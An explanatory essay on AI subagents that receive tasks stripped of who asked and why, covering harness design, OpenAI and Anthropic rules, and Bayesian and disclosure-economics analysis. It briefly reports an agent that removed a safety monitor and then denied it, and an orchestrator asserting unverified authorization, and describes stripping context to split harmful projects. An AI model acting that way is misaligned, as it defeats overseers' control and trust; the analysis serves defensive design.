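# How AI subagents should act when a task arrives without its origin or purpose

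## Subagents, and how a task loses its origin and purpose

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. It takes in information, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses again. When a job is large, one agent, called the orchestrator, often divides it and sends the parts to subagents. A subagent is an AI agent that receives its task from another agent rather than directly from a person. Each subagent returns a result, and the orchestrator combines the results into an answer for the person who asked.

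Engineers divide jobs this way largely because a language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, puts the usual limit at about 1,000,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) and notes that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, describes a related problem, in which test logs and exploration notes bury the useful parts of a long conversation. A subagent does the bulky reading in its own context and returns a summary.

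The harness is the software that runs the agents and controls what text each one receives. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word only for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and resumes work. The wider sense is more useful for subagents, because a subagent can judge a task only by the text the harness gives it and what it can look up with its tools.

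Two parts of that text, provenance and purpose, help determine whether a task is acceptable. Provenance is the record of who made the original request and which agents passed it on. Purpose is the stated reason for the task, or the larger job it serves. Together they make up the task context. A call is one task that one subagent receives, and it has missing context when it includes neither provenance nor purpose.

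### From a person's request to a subagent's prompt

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* traces a session in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using representative token counts. The user first reports a login fault by typing "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh". Claude, the orchestrator, reads the relevant files, repairs the fault and runs the tests. The user then types "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it". By this point the orchestrator's context holds a little under 20,000 tokens, including its standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, project rules, both requests and the code it has read.

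The orchestrator now writes the subagent's task, "Research session timeout handling in this codebase." The task leaves out the planned repair ("then fix it"), the history of the login fault and any mention of a person. The harness adds about 900 tokens of standing instructions, 1,800 of project rules and 970 for tools and skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of work). The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary.

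Willison published a real session that went the same way. Willison had asked Claude Code to make the comparison view on a website mark the individual characters that had changed, in a darker red or green. The first subagent's prompt began "Find the code that implements the diff view" and listed four kinds of code to look for, along with directories and keywords. It described the search in far more detail than Willison had, but left out the reason for it. The subagent found the code anyway, and the orchestrator had what it needed to start on the change.

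### Fresh and copied conversations

Most of these harnesses start a subagent with a fresh context. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, this usually contains the subagent's own standing instructions, the task message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It may also contain skills and a list of other agents the subagent can message. It leaves out the conversation, the files the orchestrator has already read and the orchestrator's saved notes. The project's instruction files may give some idea of what the work is for, but two of the built-in subagents, which search code and gather material for plans, start without them. Anthropic tells developers who build on the same software that the prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it must include any file path, error message or decision the subagent needs.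 Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, also starts its subagents with a clean context.

Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a manual page for the Hermes agent, has a warning titled "Subagents Know Nothing". Apart from project files, a Hermes subagent receives only a goal field and a context field, both filled in by the orchestrator. The manual's example of a bad call is "Fix the error". Its example of a good call gives the file, the line, the type of error, the function that causes it, the project's location and the Python version. That is probably enough to do the work, but it leaves out who wants the repair and what the program does. Engineers use "context" to mean whatever a worker needs to succeed, so a call can include plenty of that and still lack task context.

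The alternative is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of everything the orchestrator has seen. OpenClaw, another agent harness, offers both modes. It isolates subagents by default, which uses fewer tokens, and recommends a fork for work that depends on earlier results or nuanced instructions in the conversation. IBM's assistant Bob also withholds the conversation from its subagents by default, but Bob can turn on a setting that shares it.

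In OpenAI's Codex, the orchestrator can choose how much of the conversation each subagent inherits. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, reports that Codex copies the full history by default but doesn't allow a full copy for a subagent with a specialised role or a different model. Vaughan recommends giving specialists no history, and gives the example of a security reviewer that starts with only its role instructions and a one-sentence request to review a particular code change. So even when a harness copies the history by default, the subagent responsible for finding problems may receive the least background.

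A copy also preserves only what somebody wrote down. A fork of the login session would show the subagent which larger job its research served, but not who the person was or whether they had any right to change the code, because nobody had typed that.

### Why context goes missing

The cases above result from harness design, which limits what subagents see to reduce cost and keep them focused. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* lists as a principle of the company's Agent Development Kit (ADK) that every subagent sees "the minimum context required" and uses tools to ask for more. Copying the orchestrator's history to a subagent can also cause faults. The developers of Trellis, software that supplies working instructions to coding agents, found that a subagent with a copied history could see the orchestrator's record of starting subagents, apply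 the rule about waiting for them to itself, and end up waiting for itself. They now instruct the orchestrator to pass no history.

Summarising removes more. The orchestrator's task message is already a summary, and a subagent that starts its own subagents summarises it again. Claude Code allows three such layers by default, and OpenAI's multi-agent service sets no fixed limit on depth. When a session outgrows its context window, Claude Code also replaces the conversation with a structured summary, which in Anthropic's worked example is about an eighth of the original length. This summary keeps the person's requests and intent, pending tasks, and errors with their fixes, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. A purpose the person stated outright should therefore survive in the orchestrator's context, while one that appeared only in a document the orchestrator opened is easier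 to lose.

Privacy is another reason to leave things out. If a hospital's orchestrator wants a column of test results converted to different units, the subagent can do the arithmetic without the patients' names or diagnoses, and the hospital would be right to withhold them. OpenAI encrypts the messages that agents in its multi-agent service send one another, which hides the text from the application that started the job, but the receiving agent can still read it. OpenAI also warns that in a related service for running agent sessions, the record of coordination between agents can omit the content of messages, so a developer may not be able to tell from that record whether a subagent received a reason.

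Some software has no dedicated place to record who asked for a task or why. A message in OpenAI's multi-agent service has a type, a task name, a sender and a payload, and the sender is another agent. The person's identity and reason reach the subagent only if the orchestrator writes them in the payload. In its fixed instructions, OpenAI tells the orchestrator that its team works "to fulfill the user's goals", but tells each subagent that its team works "to complete a task". Older programs can be even more limited. A company may connect an agent to a job queue that its engineers built years earlier, with a field for the job but none for the reason. OpenAI's *Subagents* setup page describes an experimental batch mode in Codex that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet and fills in a template such as "Review {path} owned by {owner}". If the template doesn't include a reason, none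 of the subagents in the batch receive one.

A task can also lose its origin through plain error, though the evidence is anecdotal. In *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a question on a Google developer forum, a user tried to keep one agent's output from reaching the next, but the setting they used removed the person's first message and left the agents' messages in place. In *Gemini Run Live multi-agent mode doesn't sync chat history across agents*, another user asked a search agent to repeat the first message of the conversation and got back the orchestrator's greeting. The user suspected that agents never receive the message that triggers a handoff. The agent's reply is consistent with that, although a model's account of its own context is weak evidence.

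The remaining cause is stripping, the deliberate removal of a task's context so that the subagent cannot use it to judge the task. A person who expects a refusal might delete the sentence that would provoke it, or set up an orchestrator to do so. The resulting prompt can be identical to one that a harness produced to keep prompts short. This matters for safety because someone can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless.

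### Four calls without context

Four calls make the difficulty concrete. Each reaches a subagent with a task and no word of who asked for it or why.

- Call A asks the subagent to put all the dates in a spreadsheet into one format.
- Call B asks it to check whether a named web server has a known security flaw.
- Call C asks it to delete old files from a named storage folder.
- Call D asks it a laboratory question about a dangerous pathogen.

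It is hard to think of a purpose that would make Call A dangerous. In Call B, the server's owner would use the answer to repair the flaw, while an intruder would use it to get in. Call C is routine cleanup if nobody needs the files, but if somebody does and no copy exists, the loss is permanent, even if nobody meant any harm. Call D could come from a hospital laboratory or from someone trying to make a weapon, and at worst it would do far more harm than the other three.

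Missing context differs from context that is present but defective. Suppose Call C came through a harness with a field for purpose, and the sender left it blank. That context would be empty, whereas with missing context the sender may have had no place to give a reason. If the call instead included the sentence "The owner has approved this deletion," the context would be unverified until the subagent found a record of the approval, and false if the owner had approved nothing. If the same prompt also told the subagent to keep every file in the folder, the context would be contradictory. In these last cases the subagent has a statement it can try to check, which it lacks when context is missing.

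When an orchestrator tries to supply missing context, it can add claims that the subagent cannot verify. *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a user who told a subagent, in one line, to open pull requests (proposals to merge changes into shared code). The orchestrator rewrote the line as a long brief. It guessed a branch name, added task lists that the user called stale, and stated that "commits and pushes are authorized". The authorization was a reasonable inference, since opening a pull request normally involves both steps, but the subagent had only the orchestrator's word for it. A reply on the forum explained that Cursor instructs the orchestrator to write a highly detailed description because the subagent cannot see the user's message. Anthropic limits the effect of such statements in Claude Code by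 specifying that no message from any agent counts as the user's approval when an action is waiting for permission.

### Two questions

A subagent with missing context has to settle what the gap tells it and what to do about the task. There are three main answers to the first question:

- It should infer nothing, because harnesses drop context from innocent and harmful jobs alike.
- It should infer that someone removed the context, and treat the gap as a warning.
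- It should apply the strictest public standard, which means treating the requester as an anonymous member of the public to whom no one has granted extra latitude.

The second question also has three:

- It should comply, which is a fail-open default: the call proceeds when the information needed to judge it is absent.
- It should refuse, which is a fail-closed default: the absence of that information blocks the call.
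- It should decide by how much harm the task could do, which is a hazard-tiered default: the greater the possible harm, the more context the subagent requires.

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A subagent that infers nothing from a task's missing origin and purpose may still refuse Call D, because a mistake there could do so much harm. Another that suspects someone removed them may still reformat the dates in Call A, since even a dishonest requester could do little with the result.

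## What developers' published rules say about unexplained requests

OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, that bears on both questions. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In its announcement of that version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A task with no stated origin or purpose is one of those situations.

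OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the person's full situation, what they intend, how they will use the answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI gives this as one reason to write specific rules in advance. A subagent usually knows even less, because it hasn't seen the person's own words.

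The Spec describes intended behaviour, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI wants from a subagent but weaker evidence of what a subagent will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It also notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

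### Levels of authority

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The table gives the ranking from the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that compares the 2026 version with the one it replaced, says the ranking is fundamentally the same.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
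|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages can also change system-level defaults |
| Developer | The programmer or company building on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
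| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Any instruction above it, or context that implies one |
| No authority | Text from the model itself, tool results, quoted or untrusted text | The model ignores instructions here unless a higher level tells it to follow them |

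A rule's level determines who can override it. Users can't override a root rule, but they can override a user-level default by explicitly asking. Guidelines don't require an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

### When the request is unclear

Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The user gives no reason for wanting the plan, and the model doesn't ask for one. It should write the plan without first making the user answer ethical questions. For a subagent, this favours doing the work, at least when the task is legal and the worst use of the result would do only modest harm.

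The company asks for more caution when a wrong guess would do more harm. The 2025 Spec told the model to confirm before a high-stakes action if it was unclear where its instructions came from, and to limit irreversible harm if the goals were unclear. A subagent that receives a task without its origin or purpose closely fits both conditions.

The 2026 text keeps at least the substance of this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, describes guidance that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically asks before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz adds that the model should try to cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request, and should ask for clarification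 or offer a safer alternative where needed. Neither account gives the guidance's level of authority, so it isn't clear whether a user could tell the model to stop asking.

KIberblick reports that, in the new text, OpenAI also tells its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. An orchestrator that followed these rules would label its guesses when passing on a task, unlike the one in the Cursor bug report, which presented its guess about authorization as fact.

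Under the new text, models should also respect what OpenAI calls contextual integrity, meaning that information which suits one audience may not suit another. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. If an orchestrator applied the same principle to its subagents, it could send one a task without its origin or purpose because it was following the rules.

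### Side effects and delegation

For tools, OpenAI uses "side effect" to mean a change that the model's action makes in the world, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI asks the model to weigh finishing the task quickly and well against avoiding irreversible actions, keeping its actions in proportion to the goal and reducing bad surprises.

In October 2026 OpenAI changed control of side effects from a root rule to a user-level principle, according to the changelog that Mowshowitz quotes, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That may be right for a person typing into ChatGPT, but the change could matter more for a subagent. If the orchestrator's message counts as a user's instruction, the orchestrator can cancel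 the protection with a phrase such as "delete without checking", and the subagent cannot find out whether any person wanted that.

A related root-level rule in the 2026 text requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. The rule suits subagents well because a prompt with no person and no reason in it can easily resemble a test question, and a subagent that mistook it for one might delete real files, believing they weren't real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. The exception for explicit instructions is another weakness, because an orchestrator could wrongly tell its subagent that nothing in the folder is real.

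OpenAI's rules also cover delegation. The 2025 Spec required the model to keep its subagents within the scope it had originally agreed with the user. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed "respecting scopes of autonomy" among the habits that trust in more independent systems would depend on. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision adds a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, but does not give the note's level.

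Both rules mainly bind the orchestrator. Suppose a company tells its orchestrator to leave other people's servers alone, and the orchestrator then sends Call B, the check for a known security flaw, to a subagent. The orchestrator has broken the rule on delegation, but the subagent can't detect this because it never saw the conversation containing the restriction. It also can't keep to the agreed scope unless the orchestrator describes that scope in the task.

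### Whose instruction is an orchestrator's message?

Several of these rules depend on how much authority an orchestrator has over its subagents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. An orchestrator is a fourth party, and its message can take three different positions in the ranking.

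If the subagent judges the message's authority by who wrote it, the message has none, because a language model wrote it and OpenAI ranks text from the model lowest, together with tool results. A subagent that applied this strictly would ignore every task it received.

If a subagent judges a task's authority by where the text appears, the result depends on the harness. The application, not the model, assigns each message in a conversation a role. Under OpenAI's definition, the user role covers what end users type and also serves as a "catch-all" for other data supplied to the model. The orchestrator's task therefore has a user's authority if the harness starts a fresh conversation and puts the task where a person's request would normally go, and more authority if the harness puts it among the developer's instructions.

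A message's role is also poor evidence of who is behind a task. Developers can send the model any sequence of messages, including replies labelled as the model's own that no model wrote. OpenAI acknowledges that, in applications built on its models, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The ranking still works because it depends only on the role, so a subagent can know that it should follow an instruction, other things being equal, without knowing who wanted the work done.

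Under the ranking, a higher-level instruction can delegate authority to text that otherwise has none, so a developer can write into a subagent's standing instructions that it should carry out the orchestrator's tasks. The developer can also set limits, for instance by allowing searches whenever the orchestrator requests them but requiring a record of a person's approval for deletions. Anthropic sets a similar limit in Claude Code, where no agent's message counts as the user's approval.

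### Advice for whoever writes the task

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to "Give the reason, not only the request". It says the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request, because it can then connect the task to relevant information and doesn't have to guess the intent. The guide includes a template with spaces for the larger task, the people it is for and what the result will let them do, followed by the request.

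An orchestrator could use the same template. In Anthropic's example session, the subagent received only "Research session timeout handling in this codebase." A fuller version might begin, "I'm fixing how this application handles session timeouts for the developer I'm working with. They need to know which code to change." That adds about twenty words, which is very little compared with the files the subagent then read.

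The template covers a task's purpose better than its origin. The people who will use a result are not always the people who asked for it, and the template has no space for whether anyone approved the work. Anthropic recommends giving the reason as a way to get better results. A model could also check the reason before it agrees to help, but that is not part of Anthropic's argument for including it.

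To deal with gaps after work has begun, the guide suggests telling an orchestrator to step in if a subagent "is missing relevant context", which relies on the agent that left the context out to notice that it is missing. The guide also reports that subagents with a fresh context tend to check work better than a model reviewing its own. This is consistent with giving reasons, because Anthropic has these checkers compare the work with a specification, which describes what the work is supposed to achieve.

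Google's principle for its Agent Development Kit is that each subagent should see the minimum context required. This seems to conflict with telling a subagent the purpose of its task, unless the developer counts one sentence of purpose as part of the minimum. Google's wording leaves that choice to the developer.

Anthropic's guide is more specific about when an agent should stop. It suggests telling agents to pause for the user only before a destructive or irreversible action, at a real change of scope, or when the work needs something only the user can provide. For unattended agents, it recommends proceeding without asking when an action is reversible and follows from the original request. A subagent that hasn't seen the original request can often judge whether an action is reversible, but not whether it follows from that request.

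### The four calls under these rules

Call A, the reformatting of dates, is easy under either company's rules. The subagent should assume good intentions and do the work, preferably on a copy. The missing purpose could still cause an error, because 03/04 means March 4 to an American reader and 3 April to a British one. A sentence about who will use the spreadsheet would settle which to write. Without it, the subagent can sensibly follow OpenAI's guidance to state assumptions by picking the reading that fits the other rows and reporting that it did so.

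Call C, the deletion of old files, gets the most guidance. Deletion can be irreversible, so OpenAI's considerations favour moving the files to a holding folder and reporting where they are. Anthropic would have the agent pause for the user before a destructive step, and check that the evidence supports that particular deletion before running the command. A subagent that has only a delete command and no way to reach a person can return the task unfinished and explain why. But if the orchestrator has added "delete permanently, do not ask", what the subagent should do under OpenAI's 2026 text depends on whether the harness gives that instruction a user's authority.

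The rules don't settle Call B. Checking a server for a flaw usually changes nothing on it, so the guidance on irreversible actions barely applies, and the assumption of good intentions favours going ahead. The harm would come later, from how somebody used the answer, which OpenAI admits the model rarely knows. Root rules also prohibit the model from breaking the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the new text gives this more emphasis. The check's legality can depend on whether the server's owner agreed to it, which the call leaves out. The subagent may get an answer by asking the orchestrator, but it would have only the orchestrator's word for it.

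In Call D, the laboratory question about a pathogen, the right response depends largely on what is being asked. OpenAI's commitments at the head of the Spec rule out any help with creating biological weapons, and Mowshowitz found those commitments unchanged in 2026. If an answer would give such help, the subagent should refuse regardless of who is asking or why. If any hospital laboratory's handbook answers the question, the subagent should assume good intentions. The general rules don't settle the questions in between, which a laboratory would ask for good reasons and a weapon-maker for bad ones. OpenAI does say that when two root rules, the highest-ranked kind, conflict, the model should default to inaction, but a subagent with Call D may have only one relevant rule and too few facts to apply it.

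Worked examples could fill gaps like these. OpenAI describes its examples as few in number and often set near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz disagrees about many of the new ones, complaining that they have "overdetermined answers" and fail to teach what the Spec requires in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when several reasons each support it on their own, so a reader can't tell which was decisive. The bill-paying agent shows the problem, though Mowshowitz does not apply the criticism to that example. Money is about to leave the account, the payment may be hard to recover, and changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so almost any rule would require the agent to ask. A more useful example would keep the bank details the same and remove any record of who requested the payment.

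## Whether missing context is neutral or a sign of removal

The developers' rules require a subagent to take more care when it is unsure, but they don't specify how unsure it should be when a task arrives without its origin or purpose. Whether the missing context is neutral or a sign that someone removed it depends on how often harmful and benign tasks each arrive without context, so the same calculation covers both possibilities.

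### One calculation for both readings

Here, a task is harmful if carrying it out would contribute to serious harm, and benign otherwise. The subagent can roughly estimate the probability that a task is harmful from its wording alone. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how the missing context changes that estimate. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

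Odds of harm, given missing context = prior odds × (share of harmful calls lacking context ÷ share of benign calls lacking context)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so that seeing it gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Missing context is therefore neutral when the ratio is exactly 1, evidence of harm when it is higher, and evidence of innocence when it is lower.

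The table works through three invented cases. Each has 100,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful, so the probability of harm starts at 0.1%.

| Case | Harmful calls lacking context | Benign calls lacking context | Ratio | Probability of harm when context is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context is rare | 100 of 100 (100%) | 89,910 of 99,900 (90%) | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| Context is routine | 50 of 100 (50%) | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 50 | 4.8% |
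| Attackers forge context | 1 of 100 (1%) | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 1 | 0.1% |

When few calls come with context, a subagent learns almost nothing from its absence, because nearly every benign call lacks it, as does every harmful one. When context is routine, the probability of harm rises almost fiftyfold if it is missing, even though only half the harmful calls lack it. About 95 of every 100 calls without context are still benign, so a subagent could be right to treat missing context as a warning but would usually be mistaken if it concluded that such a call was harmful.

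The share of harmful calls that lack context can't exceed 100%, so its ratio to the share of benign calls that lack context can't exceed 1 divided by the benign share. However attackers behave, the ratio is at most 1.11 if 90% of benign calls lack context, 10 if 10% do, and 100 if 1% do.

The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose 90% of benign calls lack context but only 20% of harmful ones do, because most attackers add a reassuring story. A call with missing context then has a 0.02% chance of being harmful, well below the starting figure, while a call with an explanation has a 0.8% chance, which is above it.

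The chance that a call is harmful differs from the chance that someone stripped its context. Suppose context is routine and accidents remove it from harmful calls as often as from benign ones. Accidents then account for one of the 50 harmful calls without context, and stripping accounts for the other 49, or about 4.7% of all 1,049 calls with missing context. Where context is rare, the harness would have dropped it from about 90 of the 100 harmful calls anyway. Stripping therefore made a difference to roughly 10 of the 90,010 calls without context, or one in 9,000.

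The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. With a ratio of 50, the probability of harm from a task like Call A, which reformats dates, might rise from one in a million to one in 20,000. For a task that started at 1 in 20, it would rise to about 72%. How high the probability must be before a subagent should stop depends on how bad the harm would be.

One easy mistake with this calculation is to borrow a ratio from a different harness. Receiving no conversation history is unusual for a general-purpose subagent in Codex, but not in Claude Code. A fresh subagent can't see other calls to learn what is normal, so the developer would have to state it in the subagent's standing instructions.

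The other mistake is to count the same gap twice. If one orchestrator sends two tasks without context, both gaps probably have the same cause, so the second adds very little evidence. Where tasks routinely come with context, a subagent that treated the two gaps as independent would multiply the odds of harm by 50 twice and estimate a 71% chance of harm instead of about 4.8%.

### A measurement from web browsers

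Web engineers faced a similar problem years ago. When a browser requests something from a site, it often includes a Referer header, a line of text that gives the address of the page that started the request. This is a simple form of provenance. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, measured how often the header is missing.

Cross-site request forgery is an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, where the visitor may already be logged in. The other site treats the request as the visitor's own. In late 2007, Gmail had a flaw of this kind that let an attacker add a filter to someone's account and forward their mail.

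A site can defend itself by checking the header and rejecting requests that started on another site's page. If the header is missing, the site must either accept the request (fail open), which Barth and colleagues call lenient validation, or block it (fail closed), which is strict validation.

Lenient validation gives little protection, because an attacker can make the browser leave out the Referer header. Facebook's login form used lenient validation at the time, and an attacker could get round it by first sending the visitor to a page with an FTP address, since the major browsers sent no Referer header from such pages. Strict validation stops this attack, but it also shuts out honest visitors whose header is missing for another reason.

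To find out how many visitors that would be, the researchers spent $100 on advertisements on each of two networks between April 5 and 8, 2008. The advertisements got 283,945 showings from 163,767 distinct internet addresses. Each one made the browser send requests to two servers in the researchers' laboratory, some over HTTP and some over HTTPS, the encrypted version. The header was missing for roughly 3% to 11% of visitors over HTTP, and for 0.05% to 0.22% over HTTPS.

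The difference helped to show what was removing the headers. Many networks route traffic through intermediate computers, which can delete a header from an unencrypted request but usually can't alter an encrypted one. Browsers were rarely responsible, because their own record of the referring page survived more often than the header did. The header disappeared more often from requests between sites than from requests within a site. Barth and colleagues took this as a sign that whoever removed it was protecting privacy, since the header can reveal what somebody searched for or the address of a page on a company's internal network.

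They concluded that strict validation was practical over HTTPS but not over HTTP, where it would turn away too many real visitors. Barth later wrote on a web-standards mailing list that people who ran large sites considered losing even 3% of potential customers unacceptable.

The same figures limit how strong the evidence from a missing header can be. Over HTTP, 3% to 11% of honest requests lack the header, so the likelihood ratio can be no higher than about 9 to 33. Over HTTPS, the limit is between 450 and 2,000. Even if an attacker suppresses the header every time over both protocols, its absence is much stronger evidence over HTTPS because so few honest requests lack it.

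Most subagents are probably worse placed than a website on unencrypted HTTP to judge whether missing context was removed. If a harness starts every subagent without the conversation and the orchestrator writes only what the work requires, well over half of benign calls could easily lack task context, which would keep the ratio below 2.

Browsers have another advantage over agents because they fill in the Referer header themselves. An attacker can usually suppress the header but can't forge it, except through a few documented bugs. A subagent's task is ordinary text, so whoever writes it can add a false purpose as easily as leave out the true one.

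Barth and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Origin header. It names the site that started a request but not the particular page, which removes most of the reason to block it. A browser that supports the header includes it with every request of the type meant for making changes, and sends the word "null" if it withholds the origin. A site can then distinguish an old browser, which sends no such header, from a newer one that is withholding the origin. In the advertising experiment, networks removed the new header from fewer than 0.05% of requests of this type over HTTP.

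A harness could do the same with a purpose field that always has a value, even if that value is "withheld". The hospital that wants its test results converted could then keep its reasons private, and the field would show the subagent that this was deliberate. At present, the subagent can't distinguish a reason withheld on purpose from one the orchestrator left out by oversight.

### The argument that silence reveals bad news

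The three cases treat the share of calls without context as fixed, but what people leave out depends partly on how they expect others to react. Economists have studied this with sellers and buyers, and their best-known result is that buyers should infer that a seller who stays silent is hiding something unfavorable.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since vagueness never gains the seller anything,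 the seller may as well give the exact number.

With many senders, the same thing happens in stages. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades at first. The rest average 2.9, so an employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who doesn't reveal their grades, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would benefit from doing so. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal their grades too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from disclosure.

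In the odds formula, unraveling drives the share of good senders who stay silent towards zero. The ratio then grows without limit, and silence becomes close to proof that the sender is bad. A subagent that reasoned this way would treat any call without context as harmful.

The result needs several premises:

- **The sender knows the facts, and the recipient knows this.** Grossman's buyers are certain that the seller has counted the apples.
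- **The sender can prove what it says.** Grossman has in mind claims like the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check and a seller can guarantee in writing. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" doesn't qualify, because it is too vague to check.
- **Speaking is free.** Explaining a doctor's research to a patient might take four years of medical school, so Grossman leaves such cases out.
- **The sender wants to make the best possible impression.** The seller's only aim is a high price.
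- **The recipient assumes the worst, and the sender expects this.** Otherwise a seller with a bad product could stay quiet and pass for average.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a model where a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything relevant.

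Milgrom also worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A limit on space therefore makes omissions less suspicious, but still somewhat suspicious, at least when the salesman picks the data that look best. An orchestrator with limited space is more likely to pick what the subagent needs for the work, in which case the subagent can infer much less from what was left out.

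### Senders with nothing to disclose

Milgrom's result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data uncertain, but didn't pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the company's earnings. In the resulting model, as Smith presents it, the manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it.

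This example adapts an exercise in Smith's slides, using grades and invented numbers, to show the effect. Of 1,000 students, 250 have an average of 2.0, 500 have 3.0 and 250 have 4.0. Suppose 90% have received their transcripts and can show them, while the other 10% are still waiting and can't prove that they are. Students with 3.0 or 4.0 show their transcripts if they have them, and those with 2.0 stay silent either way.

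An employer now meets 325 silent students, made up of all 250 with low grades and 75 better students whose transcripts haven't arrived. Their average is about 2.3, which is above 2.0, so the students with low grades are better off staying silent, and the unraveling stops before it reaches them. If only half the students had received transcripts, the silent group would be 625 students with an average of 2.8, and silence would be barely worse than a typical grade.

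The odds formula gives the same answer. When 90% of transcripts are delivered, all the weak students are silent and so are 10% of the others, so the ratio is 10. The chance that a silent student has low grades rises from 25% to 77%. When half are delivered, the ratio is 2 and the chance rises only to 40%. The weak students behave the same way in both cases, but the chance is lower in the second because more of the other students have an innocent reason for being silent.

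This result holds generally. In the one-sender case that opens *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a higher chance that the sender is informed always makes silence more likely to be concealment, provided the sender's rule for when to speak stays the same. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several later models, unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove a lack of it. Such a sender can also present part of the evidence as the whole, for example by showing only the good stretch of a trading record.

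Dye's reply weakens the inference from silence but does not remove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes full skepticism as "inappropriate" when some sellers have nothing to tell, but adds that sellers with bad enough news will then hide among them. Similarly, if a harness often drops context by accident, a subagent can infer less from any one gap, and an attacker can remove context with less risk of suspicion.

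The unraveling can also stop if speaking is a burden. In the earlier example, students' grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If proving a grade is as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, then by the equation in Smith's slides, everyone below 2.4 stays silent. Silent students average 2.2, which is also what a student with 2.4 would have after subtracting the 0.2 burden.

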